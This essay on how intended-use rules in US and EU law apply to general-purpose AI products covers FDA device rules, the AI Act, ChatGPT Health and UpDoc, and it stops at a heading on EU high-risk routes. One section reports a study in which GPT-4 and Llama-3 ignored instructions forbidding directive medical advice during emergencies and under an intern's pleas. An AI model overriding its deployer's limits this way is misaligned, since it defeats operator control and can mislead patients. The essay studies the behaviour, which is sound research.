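# Intended use and off-label use of general-purpose AI products

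## What a declared use is, and how a product leaves it

A product's intended use is the purpose its maker offers it for. The law requires makers of medical devices, and of many other goods that can hurt people, to state that purpose, and regulators and courts judge the product against the statement. When a person or company uses the product for another purpose, lawyers call it off-label use, misuse or a change of intended purpose, depending on the product and the country.

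The arrangement suits a product that does one thing. A general-purpose AI product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini will draft a letter, debug a program, explain a blood test and keep a lonely person company, and its maker cannot list in advance what people will ask of it. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) tried to turn the European Union's AI rules into technical tests for large language models, the text-generating systems these products run on. They remark that such models may have uses nobody can foresee, which makes them hard to evaluate. Makers still declare uses for their products, often by excluding certain users and purposes in the terms of service.

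### Why product law starts from a declared use

In US law, whether an object is a medical device depends on its declared use. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*, a device is broadly an instrument, machine or similar article intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Congress has since excluded some kinds of software, but one of two identical programs can still be a device while the other is not, because their makers offer them for different purposes.

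The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, sorts them into three classes by risk. According to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*, the class depends on the device's intended use and its narrower indications for use. A scalpel's intended use is to cut tissue, and a label offering it for incisions in the cornea would add an indication. Devices in Class III, the riskiest, generally need full premarket approval. A Class I or II device that is not exempt needs a 510(k), a filing in which the maker argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

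The declared use also determines what the evidence must cover. Under the U.S. Code, officials judge a device's safety and effectiveness for the people the maker represents or intends it for, and under stated conditions of use. A finding of safety therefore applies only to those people and conditions. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, similarly defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a chatbot's failure at a task outside that purpose doesn't count as poor performance under the Act.

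The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* calls for label directions that let a layperson use a device safely for its intended purposes, with the usual doses for people of different ages and physical conditions. The directions should also cover the device's common uses, so a maker cannot always leave a popular use off the label.

Finally, the declaration helps to decide who is at fault. If a maker tested its product properly for the declared use, it can answer a complaint by saying that the user went outside that use. For drugs, the FDA explains in *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* that clinicians may generally prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use when they judge it medically appropriate, but that the FDA has not determined that the drug is safe and effective for that use. The clinician has to make that judgement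 instead.

### The American and European definitions

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* defines intended use as the "objective intent of the persons legally responsible for the labeling of an article". "Objective" here means that officials judge intent from outward signs, such as a firm's claims, the article's design and the circumstances in which the firm distributes it.

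The AI Act uses the term "intended purpose" instead. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the intended setting and circumstances of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. An American official may therefore reason from a product's design, while a European one starts with the provider's documents. A product's declared use is whatever its maker says it is for, in any document and under either system.

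Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that departs from the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". "Misuse" does not imply blame here. A conscientious doctor can misuse a system in this sense as easily as a fraudster can, because the term covers any departure from the intended purpose that one could reasonably have expected.

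White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) objects that the definition doesn't specify whose intention counts (the provider's, the deployer's or a third party's) or whether an intention can be inferred if the party never stated it. The first objection looks weak, since the definition of intended purpose names the provider. The second is stronger, and it matters a good deal for chatbots. Misuse is any use outside the intended purpose, so a provider has more misuse to consider if it declares a narrow purpose. If it declares its product fit for anything, it has almost no misuse to foresee, but nearly everything its customers do becomes an intended use.

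### Where AI makers declare use

An AI company may describe the purpose of one product in several places, and the descriptions differ in who stands behind them.

| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device labeling | The device maker | The FDA before sale, unless the device is exempt; the FDA again afterwards | Statutory: misleading labeling makes a device "misbranded" |
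| AI Act instructions for use | The provider of a high-risk system | The provider itself or, for some systems, an independent body; national authorities later | Statutory, once the high-risk rules apply |
| Model card | The model developer | Usually no outsider before publication | Little of its own; possible evidence of intent |
| Usage policy | The company that sells the product or access to the model | Usually no outsider | Contract with the customer; possible evidence of intent |
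| Advertising | The seller | Regulators and courts, usually after publication | Rules against misleading claims; evidence of intended use |

A product's label is what appears on its immediate container, while its labeling also includes all other written, printed or graphic matter that accompanies it. When US officials judge whether labeling or advertising is misleading, they also consider what it omits, including the consequences of customary uses that the maker never prescribed.

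The AI Act's instructions for use are the nearest European counterpart, but the Act requires them only for high-risk systems, which face its heaviest product duties because of their intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what the instructions must include, such as the intended purpose, the accuracy that the provider found in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstance, including misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. "When appropriate", the provider must also report performance for the specific groups on whom it intends the system to be used. These requirements do not apply yet. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

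A model card is a short document in which a developer states what a trained model is for, what it is not for, and how it scored in tests, sometimes broken down by group. Its readers are mainly engineers and researchers. Laws may require developers to record some of the same information, but the name "model card" gives a document no special legal standing.

Ordinary customers are more likely to see the usage policy, a set of contractual rules listing the uses and users that an AI company forbids. The company can enforce these rules by closing an account. But a contract binds only its parties, and a forbidden use often harms someone else, such as a patient who never opened the app.

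The AI Act's definition of intended purpose does not mention usage policies. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would still count them, along with terms of service and other contracts, but would give little weight to an exclusion that the rest of the provider's presentation contradicts. The guidelines would not bind courts even in final form.

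### New task, new population, new setting

People can leave a declared use in three ways, and each leaves a different hole in the evidence.

A new task is one that the maker did not offer the product for. A firm that sells a writing assistant may never have measured how well it calculates drug doses, so a user who asks it for a dose may have no relevant test results to rely on.

A new population means that the product does the same job for different people. Some evidence exists in this case, but it is hard to know how much of it carries over, for example from adults to children. The new population may be the users or the people they use the product on, and a declaration that covers one group can easily omit the other. For example, an "adults only" rule for account holders does not cover the children an adult might ask about.

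The setting can change while the task and people stay the same. A program that nurses use on a ward, with a pharmacist checking the result, becomes riskier when a patient uses it alone at home. For this reason, American device rules treat supervision as part of the use. Directions for laypeople leave out uses that are safe only under a licensed practitioner's supervision and that the maker advertises only to practitioners.

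In practice, departures tend to mix the three. A companion app that moves from adults to teenagers may also gain a new task, because teenagers bring different problems to it.

### What "off-label" means

Medicine has dealt with such departures for decades and calls them off-label use. Pew Charitable Trusts (2017) describes off-label treatment as giving a drug at a different dose, to a different age group or for a different condition from those the FDA approved. The practice is legal, common and sometimes the standard of care. According to *Off-Label Prescribing* (2009), care in paediatrics, cancer medicine and several other fields could not continue without it.

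In the strict sense, off-label use presupposes a label that a regulator has authorised. Someone has examined the product for at least one use, and a clinician can extrapolate from that use. A general chatbot has no such label, only terms of service written by the company, so a doctor who ignores those terms has no approved use to extrapolate from. Many people still call any use outside the declared one "off-label", which is harmless as long as nobody takes it to mean that a regulator has approved the product for some other use.

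Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a firm is not regarded as intending a new use merely because it knows that clinicians prescribe or use its device that way. This protection covers only devices that the FDA has authorised or that are exempt from premarket notification, so a chatbot company cannot automatically rely on it.

### The model, the product and the people around them

A general-purpose AI model is a trained system that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. Consumers use it through an AI system, which adds an interface, instructions, filters and a name. If that system serves many purposes, as a chatbot does, the AI Act calls it a general-purpose AI system. A use can be declared for the model or for the system, and the two declarations may differ. Faults in the model can also carry over to the systems built on it.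 *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) describes such AI as a platform underneath many applications and warns of correlated failures across several high-stakes fields at once.

Five kinds of actor recur:

- The model developer trains the model. In the AI Act it is the provider of a general-purpose AI model.
- The product builder turns a model into a product and sells it under its own name. The Act calls it a downstream provider, even when it built the model itself, as the large chatbot companies did.
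- The deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of its work. A hospital is the usual example here.
- The clinician consults the system about a patient. One who works for a hospital normally acts under the hospital's authority, while one in private practice may be a deployer in her own right.
- The consumer uses the product for private ends. The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out personal, non-professional activity, so a consumer is neither provider nor deployer.

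### Three cases

Suppose a company trains a model and sells an assistant built on it. The terms of service, for both private and business customers, limit the assistant to adults and exclude medical advice.

In case A, a paediatrician uses the assistant to work out a dose for a child. The doctor is an adult, so she meets the age limit, but the terms exclude this task and do not mention child patients. She has the training to spot a wrong answer if she has time to check it.

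In case B, a firm builds the assistant into a talking toy for six-year-olds. This changes both the population and the setting. It also creates a new declared use, because the toy firm says on the box whom the toy is for. A child who talks to the toy is using it as the toy firm intended. The departure from the assistant's original declared use happened earlier, between the two companies, and parents could not see it.

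In case C, a 15-year-old uses the assistant for support with depression. The age limit clearly excludes him. The ban on medical advice might also exclude him, but much of what he wants is somebody to talk to. He uses the maker's product directly, with no clinician, hospital or second company in between.

People who write about these problems disagree about who should be responsible for an undeclared use. Some hold that the company should be responsible for the uses it declared, and that anyone who goes beyond them should be responsible for doing so. Others hold that a company should count as intending a use, even one its terms exclude, if its product can plainly do it and its marketing invites people to try it. A third view is that whoever changes the use should be responsible for it, which in case B means the toy firm. A fourth is that the model's developer should have duties for the model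 whatever its use, because the developer is the only party present in all three cases.

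## The view that the maker's declaration should decide

On this view, if a company sells a chatbot as a writing and research assistant, officials and courts should judge it as one, even if many customers ask it about their blood pressure.

### The case for a bounded claim

The first argument for this view is that a product can be tested only for a specific use. If the use is "whatever people ask", a tester doesn't know whom to recruit, which answers count as wrong or when the work is finished. A tester can work with a claim such as "insulin instructions for adults with type 2 diabetes, on a plan that a clinician has set". A specific claim also lets a regulator conclude that the product has failed, which is hard when the maker has promised nothing specific.

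Relying on the declared use also lets a firm find out before launch which claims bring which duties, and drop any claim it cannot afford to support. If the duties depended on what customers later did, a firm could become an unlicensed medical device maker because many of its users started using the product for medical purposes.

Supporters of this view compare a general chatbot to other ordinary tools. People work out doses in spreadsheets and look up symptoms in search engines, and regulators do not ask spreadsheet companies for clinical evidence. The comparison is imperfect, since a spreadsheet doesn't suggest a diagnosis, but critics still have to say where they would draw the line between general and medical tools.

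Business groups are the view's most visible supporters. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers and AI model developers, among others, responded to a discussion paper from the FDA (2026). Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the agency not to use the word "device" for tools outside the statutory definition. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. The Chamber's claim is about which products device law covers. For products that are covered, it accepts that the FDA should weigh how independently a device acts and how much a wrong output would matter.

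The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) wants the FDA to try its existing frameworks on generative AI before creating new ones. But it warns that rules built for physical devices could force such AI into "static, deterministic molds". So the industry supports the existing test for whether a product is regulated more than it supports the rules that then apply.

An interviewee named Atkins took this position in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses New Regulatory Questions for FDA, Medical Industry*. He did not expect the FDA ever to regulate ChatGPT itself, because medicine is not its intended use, but he thought the agency could regulate a similar product that a company sold to clinicians for diagnosis or treatment.

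### From a purpose to a set of duties

American device law follows much of this view, but not all of it. Under the statute, whether a product is a device depends on its intended use, and since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 this test has applied to each software function separately. One product can therefore contain both device and non-device functions. A company that had to submit its chatbot's dosing advice for review would not also have to submit the chatbot's poetry writing.

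Once a product is a device, the maker writes indications for use, which name the condition and usually the patients. A clearance covers only those indications. The maker needs a new clearance to change the intended use in a major way.

A maker must provide adequate directions for every intended use of a device, and a device without them is misbranded and illegal to sell. The Washington Legal Foundation's *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions to Meet Market* (2022) explains that the law generally forbids selling a drug or device without approved labeling for all of its intended uses. The Foundation is a free-market legal group that wants the FDA to interpret intent narrowly.

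These rules make a finding of intent burdensome for a firm. The firm usually cannot fix the problem by adding directions, because the new use may need its own clearance first. Directions for a chatbot would also be difficult to write, since it is hard to imagine a leaflet that teaches a layperson to use a general assistant safely for chest pain.

### What counts as evidence of intent

Firms and the FDA have argued for decades about how officials may prove intended use, because so much depends on it. The strict form of the view is that only a maker's promotional claims should count. The FDA has never accepted this. Since the agency first codified its regulation in 1952, the regulation has referred to the circumstances of distribution and to uses that a product's label and advertising do not mention.

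The FDA took six years to settle on the current wording. It proposed a revision in 2015 and issued a final rule in January 2017, but it then received a petition to reconsider, and the 2017 text never took effect. The agency proposed a new version in 2020 and finalized it in August 2021. According to RAPS's *FDA finalizes long-awaited intended use rule*, industry commenters again asked for a claims-only test, and the FDA again refused.

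The agency explained in the Federal Register (2021) that a claims-only test would let sellers escape regulation by omitting claims or printing false ones such as "not for human use". Courts had already dealt with both tactics. In 1985 an appeals court treated packets labeled "incense" and "not for drug use" as drugs because the circumstances showed that the vendor meant them as cocaine substitutes. In a 2001 case about balloons of laughing gas sold outside a rock concert, a judge reasoned that the lack of any label might strengthen the case against the sellers, since everybody present knew what the balloons were for.

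The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. In a 2000 tobacco case, four dissenting justices observed that the statute "does not use the word 'claimed'; it uses the word 'intended'", but the majority declined to decide the point.

Claims still matter most for some products. In 1963 a court held that ordinary honey had become a drug because its seller promoted it as a panacea. The FDA explains that claims are especially important when a product has no therapeutic effect of its own, whereas a product that does act on the body can be a drug without any claim. A chatbot fits neither pattern well. Like honey, it has many innocent uses, so an official can learn a lot from the seller's claims. But its advice can change what a patient does, whatever the seller claims.

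The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re FDA Amendments to "Intended Uses" Regulations* (2021) objects that much of the evidence the FDA proposes to use under the rule is constitutionally protected speech, and that the agency could now treat almost any statement about a product as implicit promotion. This concern has some force for AI companies, which publish test scores, research and usage figures that other firms would keep private.

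#### The 2021 protection for a firm's knowledge

The 2021 rule did give makers one express protection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials may not find that a firm intended an off-label use of an authorised or exempt device "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers prescribe or use the device that way.

Because of the word "solely", the FDA may still count the firm's knowledge alongside other evidence. The phrase about who uses the device also narrows the protection. The Federal Register defines these users as people whom a state licenses or otherwise authorises to use medical products professionally, such as doctors, dentists, nurse practitioners and pharmacists, which excludes patients and parents.

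A consumer chatbot, which has no authorisation, therefore falls outside the protection on this ground too. The rule lets officials treat knowledge of consumer use as possible evidence of intent, but that knowledge isn't enough to prove it. In most of the cases that the FDA cites, the judges also had other evidence, such as a suggestive product name or a training programme for users. However, a 1976 House committee report supports counting use itself, since it would let officials consider "use of a product in determining whether or not it is a device".

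The gap is probably deliberate. The FDA's 2021 definitions have a separate category for products with no approved medical use, such as supplements, foods and cosmetics marketed for other purposes, and the agency did not extend the protection to them. Its drafters were presumably thinking of herbal pills, but the wording would exclude a chatbot too. Anyone who wants the declaration alone to decide would have to ask the FDA to change this rule or a court to read it generously.

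### The wellness policy

Many consumer health products never reach the argument about evidence, because Congress and the FDA have chosen not to regulate them as devices. The Cures Act excluded software from the definition of a device if it is intended to support a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Under *General Wellness* (2026), which the FDA reissued on 6 January, the agency does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products are devices, or to enforce device rules against those that are.

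The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that the statute and the policy cover different claims. Software with no link to disease falls outside the statutory definition of a device. Software that connects a healthy lifestyle with a chronic disease may still be a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the device requirements. The agency can reverse that choice by issuing new guidance, whereas only Congress can repeal the statutory exclusion.

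Small differences in wording decide which rule applies, as the guidance's own examples about stress and anxiety make clear:

| What the maker claims for the software | Position in US device law, if the product is low-risk |
|---|---|
| It helps users relax or manage stress | Not a device |
| It tracks sleep and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety | Possibly a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce |
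| It helps treat an anxiety disorder | Outside the wellness policy, so ordinary device rules apply |

The policy also has limits that do not depend on the maker's wording. A product is not low-risk if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses technology that could endanger people without specific controls. The guidance's examples of dangerous technology are physical, such as lasers and radiation, and it does not address whether a long conversation with a depressed person could count.

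The January version also lists features that disqualify a product whatever its label, including treatment guidance and alerts that call for clinical action. The list may not apply to a chatbot that only answers typed questions, because it appears in a passage about sensors that estimate values such as blood pressure, and it seems more likely to cover only those sensors than all wellness products. One disqualifying feature is any reference to a specific disease. If that applied to every wellness product, it would forbid claims about living well with diabetes, which the same guidance allows a page earlier.

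Nor does a place under the policy mean that a product works. The FDA states that inclusion does not establish safety or effectiveness.

### Decision support for clinicians

The Cures Act also excluded some software that helps clinicians decide. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information about a patient, or with general material such as guidelines and studies. It must give a clinician recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. And it must let her review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

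The FDA reads the third condition as requiring software to offer more than one option, so software that gives a single answer fails it. Since January 2026, however, the agency has said it will not enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. This policy can cover a program that suggests one particular antibiotic based on symptoms and earlier prescriptions, but not a program that predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours, because a clinician in a hurry has no time to check the reasoning.

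For the final condition, the FDA recommends that makers identify the intended patients and describe the data behind the software, so that clinicians can judge whether the data represent their patients. This fits the view well, because a maker gets lighter regulation by declaring its use carefully and publishing the limits of its evidence.

General assistants show a weakness in the arrangement. A company that sells a decision tool to doctors has to explain all this to stay outside device law, but one that sells a general assistant and disclaims medical use may also stay outside without explaining any of it, even if doctors ask both products the same questions.

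None of this helps a company that wants to advise the public, because the FDA holds that software that gives such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. A consumer chatbot company must therefore rely on the wellness rules or maintain that it doesn't intend its chatbot to give medical recommendations.

The agency first issued both documents on 6 January, and replaced the decision-support guidance on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency did so without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA commissioner presented the documents as a way to promote AI innovation, although Gonzalez and Newberger also observe that neither dealt with AI specifically.

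### The European version

European device law is closer to the strict form of the view. Like the AI Act, the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines intended purpose by what the maker says, here in the label, instructions, promotional material and statements, and clinical evaluation. Under its recitals, general-purpose software is not a medical device even when people use it in a healthcare setting, and neither is software intended for lifestyle and well-being.

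The Court of Justice of the European Union had already taken this approach under the older device directive. In *Brain Products* (2012), a German company tried to stop its competitor BioSemi from selling a system for recording the brain's electrical signals because the system was not certified as a medical device. BioSemi answered that it did not offer the system for medical use. The Court held that equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. It noted that much sports equipment also measures how the body works, and that certifying all of it would be pointless.

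In *Snitem* (2017), by contrast, the industry wanted its software to count as a medical device. France required its own certification for software that helps doctors prescribe, and a trade association and Philips argued that such software was already a medical device under EU law, which would rule out the extra national step. The Court agreed for functions that use a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses, even though the software never touched the patient. But use in a medical setting was not enough, and the maker had to intend a specifically medical purpose. Where a program contained both medical and non-medical modules, only the medical ones needed certification as medical devices.

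The judgments support the idea that a general tool stays general until its maker says otherwise, but they are limited as precedents for chatbots. BioSemi sold specialised equipment, and Philips's prescribing software contained an identifiable function for checking doses. A language model has no separate dose-checking module that somebody could certify or remove.

### ChatGPT Health and UpDoc

Two products that appeared within about two weeks of each other show how much the declaration decides in practice.

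On 7 January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space in ChatGPT for health conversations. Users can connect their medical records and wellness apps, and the company offers help with understanding recent test results, preparing for appointments, planning diet and exercise, and comparing insurance. One of its sample questions is "How's my cholesterol trending?" OpenAI also states that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment." At launch, OpenAI offered it to a small group of users and excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, without giving a reason.

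OpenAI tested the product, but it chose the tests and the pass mark itself. It worked with more than 260 physicians over two years and scored the underlying model on HealthBench, its own set of health questions with physician-written grading criteria. The company also knew about the demand, since it reported that more than 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health and wellness.

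UpDoc is a phone app and web portal for managing insulin. In its clearance letter, the FDA (2025) found UpDoc substantially equivalent to an older insulin calculator called d-Nav, less than three months after receiving the application. The finding applies to the stated indications, which are prescription-only medication management for people aged 18 or over diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. A clinician sets the insulin type, the starting and maximum doses, the rules for adjusting them and the blood-glucose targets. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by typing, voice or chat, and the software applies the clinician's rules.

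The app is tightly restricted. It can change a dose by no more than 20 per cent unless the clinician decides otherwise. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

Patients talk to an "UpDoc Agent", but the FDA cleared the product as a drug-dose calculator, not as a medical chatbot. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* doesn't mention a language model, and neither do the clearance letter and its attachments. The FDA files the calculator under a regulation for devices that predict lung function, and any later change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose.

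The narrow claim made testing manageable. UpDoc's maker ran usability studies with clinicians and with adults who had type 2 diabetes and varying experience of technology, so the participants matched the declared users. The evidence was still modest, because the company did no clinical studies and relied on software tests, the usability studies and UpDoc's resemblance to d-Nav. A narrow claim helps a regulator decide what evidence to require, but the regulator may still require little.

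Even this careful declaration does not mention some populations. The FDA approved a plan of future changes in advance, so UpDoc can add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin without a new clearance. The indications specify age and diagnosis but not language, so Mandarin speakers will count as part of the declared population from the start. UpDoc must check each change against set criteria, but a declared use can make it easy to overlook whether patients report symptoms as reliably in a new language.

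UpDoc tells patients how much insulin to take and went through review, while OpenAI does not offer insulin dosing and did not seek clearance before launch. Supporters of the view will find this contrast reasonable. Critics are troubled that a user can ask ChatGPT about insulin anyway.

### Can a maker change its duties by changing its words?

On this view, whether a model is regulated can depend on whether the company describes it as a treatment for anxiety or as a companion. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) argues that language models regularly serve as mental health tools however developers label them, and that many developers deliberately use words such as "wellness" and "companionship" to avoid device status. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) makes a similar complaint about ChatGPT Health and argues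 that a maker's claims of intended use cannot prevent FDA oversight.

One reply is that the law is meant to work this way. When the seller called the honey a panacea, the promise that buyers relied on changed, even though the honey did not. A company that drops a medical claim also loses the ability to sell the product to patients and hospitals as a treatment.

Makers of specialised software also usually have to change the product to change its declared use. To become a wellness app, UpDoc would have to remove its insulin dose calculator, not just delete the word "diabetes" from its website, because the wellness guidance excludes products whose makers intend their outputs for treatment decisions such as dosing.

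This reply fails for general-purpose models. Their medical ability comes from the same training as their other abilities, so a company can withdraw the medical claim without changing what the model can do. The objection is therefore much stronger against chatbots than against the products for which lawmakers wrote these rules.

Supporters can point to the FDA's power to disregard a sham declaration. That power has worked best where a product had one real use. Nobody bought the fake incense to scent a room, so its disclaimer was false. A chatbot's disclaimer is partly true, since people do use it for thousands of other things. An official would have to decide how much medical use, or how much encouragement of it, makes the general description dishonest. The more the view relies on such judgments, the more it loses the certainty that made it attractive.

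A better argument for keeping mere knowledge of use out of the test is that companies would have good reason to stop counting users if the count could turn a product into an unlicensed device. The public would then know less about how people use these systems. OpenAI has published such a count of its health users, based on an analysis of de-identified conversations. The argument does not protect a company that advertises the use or builds features for it.

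The most defensible version of the view is that the declaration decides as long as the product's design and promotion are consistent with it. The FDA already expects something like this of wellness products, whose labeling and marketing should not go beyond the stated use. If a company excludes dosing advice, one could check whether its assistant declines to give doses. If the assistant gives them readily, the exclusion is in the terms of service but not in the product's design.

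### What the view implies for the three cases

In case A, the paediatrician who asks a general assistant for a child's dose is responsible for the decision. The company excluded medical advice and never offered the assistant for dosing, so it had no duty to her to test it on children's doses. Device law also leaves clinicians free to use products for purposes the maker has not declared. This would change if the company began to advertise the assistant to paediatricians. In Europe, *Snitem* suggests that a function for catching excessive doses would then be a medical device. In the United States, it might still not count as one if the doctor could review the basis of each answer.

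Case B is the easiest. The toy firm declared the new use, so it should test the toy with six-year-olds and take responsibility for the results. Similarly, under the U.S. Code of Federal Regulations, a seller who intends a medical device for different uses than its supplier did must provide labeling for the new uses. A talking toy is not normally a medical device, but the same principle applies. The assistant's maker can point to its adults-only terms, but this defense is weaker if it knew what the toy firm was building and helped.

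Case C is the hardest case for the view. On the strict version, the company owes the 15-year-old nothing as a person with depression, because its terms exclude him, even if it knows that many teenagers use the assistant as he does. Nobody else is there to take over the duty. A supporter would say that the company should enforce its age limit and that his parents should supervise him. On the more demanding conditional version, a company that relies on an adults-only declaration would have to design and market the assistant for adults and make a real effort to keep him out.

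## The view that capability and promotion should override the declaration

The opposing view is that the rules for a product should depend on what it does and how its maker promotes it, even if the maker declares a different use. On this view, if people will predictably ask a chatbot to diagnose them, and its maker presents it as good at health questions, terms of service that rule out diagnosis should not exempt the maker from the rules for diagnostic products. Such terms do not shorten the delay in treatment when the chatbot gives a wrong answer about a lump.

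Supporters disagree about what should override the declaration. The strong version of the view requires only that the product can do a regulated job and that people will foreseeably use it that way. The moderate version also requires the maker to have encouraged that use, through advertising, worked examples or features built for it. This is close to the conditional form of the declaration view, since both compare the maker's conduct with its words. The strong version is further from the declaration view, because it could bring a company under device law even if the company never invited a medical question.

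### The argument that health chatbots are already devices

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* argues for the strong version of this view without calling for a new statute. Quincy Martin, a student fellow at the centre, and Alex Peile, a law student, published it in May 2026. It applies the argument to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI says is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

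Martin and Peile begin with the statutory definition of a device. Nobody disputes that the FDA has authority over any product that meets that definition, or that the maker has to make sure the product complies.

They then argue that if part of ChatGPT Health has a diagnostic purpose, the FDA may regulate the product even though another part only supports a healthy lifestyle. This is slightly too broad, because American law judges each software function separately, although the FDA could still examine how one function affects another.

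The next premise is that officials judging a company's intent may look beyond its promotional claims to the product's design, the circumstances of its distribution and the company's knowledge of how customers use it. This is a fair account of the American rule.

Martin and Peile's argument also depends on the assumption that people will use ChatGPT Health to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor about a cough or a mark on the skin. This is plausible, but they give no figures for how many users want a diagnosis and how many want help with a word in a hospital letter.

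The argument depends mostly on its last premise. Martin and Peile argue that if ChatGPT Health has no guardrails to stop people seeking medical advice, their absence is an intentional feature of its design, and design is evidence of intent. But they did not test the product. They observe that its advertisements mention no safeguards against misuse, which doesn't show how it responds when somebody types in symptoms. A company may also omit guardrails for other reasons, such as being unable to build ones that allow harmless questions. Medical websites don't stop readers from diagnosing themselves either. Martin and Peile reply that a chatbot is different because it tailors its answers to the health records a user has uploaded, so the answers look like medical knowledge applied to one person.

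That reply is more convincing than the premise it is meant to defend. OpenAI deliberately connected the chatbot to medical records, so an official would not have to infer anything from a missing filter. A case based on the records, the product's name and the company's own sample questions would fit the moderate version and probably do better in court. The case would still depend on whether explaining a person's test results to her counts as diagnosis, which is an open question.

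The essay concludes that the FDA should be obligated to act. Under current law, its premises show at most that the agency has the power to act, even if ChatGPT Health is a device. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the FDA to stop states from using approved drugs for lethal injection, an unapproved use. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce.

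Martin and Peile add that chatbots have given misleading medical advice nearly 50 per cent of the time in some recent cases, and that poorer users have a financial reason to believe a false all-clear. These are good reasons for the FDA to care about chatbots, but they do not help show that a chatbot is a device, because the statutory definition depends on intent, not danger.

### Can instructions keep a chatbot out of medicine?

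The guardrail premise assumes that a maker could install effective guardrails if it wanted to. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested one easy method, telling the model what it may not do.

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 from May and October 2024. They instructed the model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it. It could therefore offer a health professional information to support her decisions, but it could not replace or direct her judgement. They specifically warned it against giving directives in time-critical emergencies. In a second round, they added 48 examples of permitted and forbidden output, copied from the FDA's guidance on decision support.

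In each conversation, the researchers asked for advice on preventive care, then for help with an emergency, and finally repeated the plea of a desperate intern who did not know what to do. The five emergencies were cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. The researchers ran each scenario five times, so each percentage below covers 25 answers. An answer counted as device-like if it gave the kind of specific diagnosis or treatment directive that would make decision-support software a device.

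| Request | GPT-4, instruction only | GPT-4, with 48 examples | Llama-3, instruction only | Llama-3, with 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The instruction worked for routine questions but failed in emergencies, and the examples did not improve the overall emergency results. GPT-4 broke the instruction more often when asked plainly than when the intern begged, so no trick was needed to get past it. Llama-3 had a clean score on preventive care, but in four conversations it began to print device-like advice and then replaced the text with an apology, apparently because of a separate filter.

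Weissman and colleagues rate every suggestion as clinically appropriate. That rating is hard to reconcile with their sample answers, in which Llama-3 recommends aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither anaphylaxis nor an overdose, and it can make a stroke worse if the cause is bleeding.

The experiment supports the claim that a general model can function as a medical device even when instructed not to. It is weaker evidence about consumer chatbots, because the instruction began by describing the model as a clinical tool. Perfect compliance might also be undesirable, since a model that strictly followed the instruction would not have recommended naloxone, the antidote, for an opioid overdose. The researchers point out that American device rules have no category for software that advises bystanders, although bystanders are supposed to give naloxone or start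 chest compressions.

They also do not conclude that chatbots are already medical devices. They suggest regulating language models that hospitals or firms formally deploy for clinical use, developing better methods for confining a model to an approved indication, and perhaps creating a new kind of authorisation for "generalized" decision support. They concede that nobody yet knows how best to assess the safety of a system with such a broad indication.

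These models are more than two years old, so the percentages should not be assumed to apply to newer ones. Developers have since trained models to follow instructions more closely, which could make the same instruction work, but also to give fuller medical answers, which could make it less effective. A model's medical answers reveal little about what its developers intended unless they were able to confine it, in which case leaving it unconfined looks much more like a choice.

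### Two routes to high-risk status in Europe

The AI Act does not ask whether a chatbot is dangerous in general. It asks whether the system falls into one of two groups.

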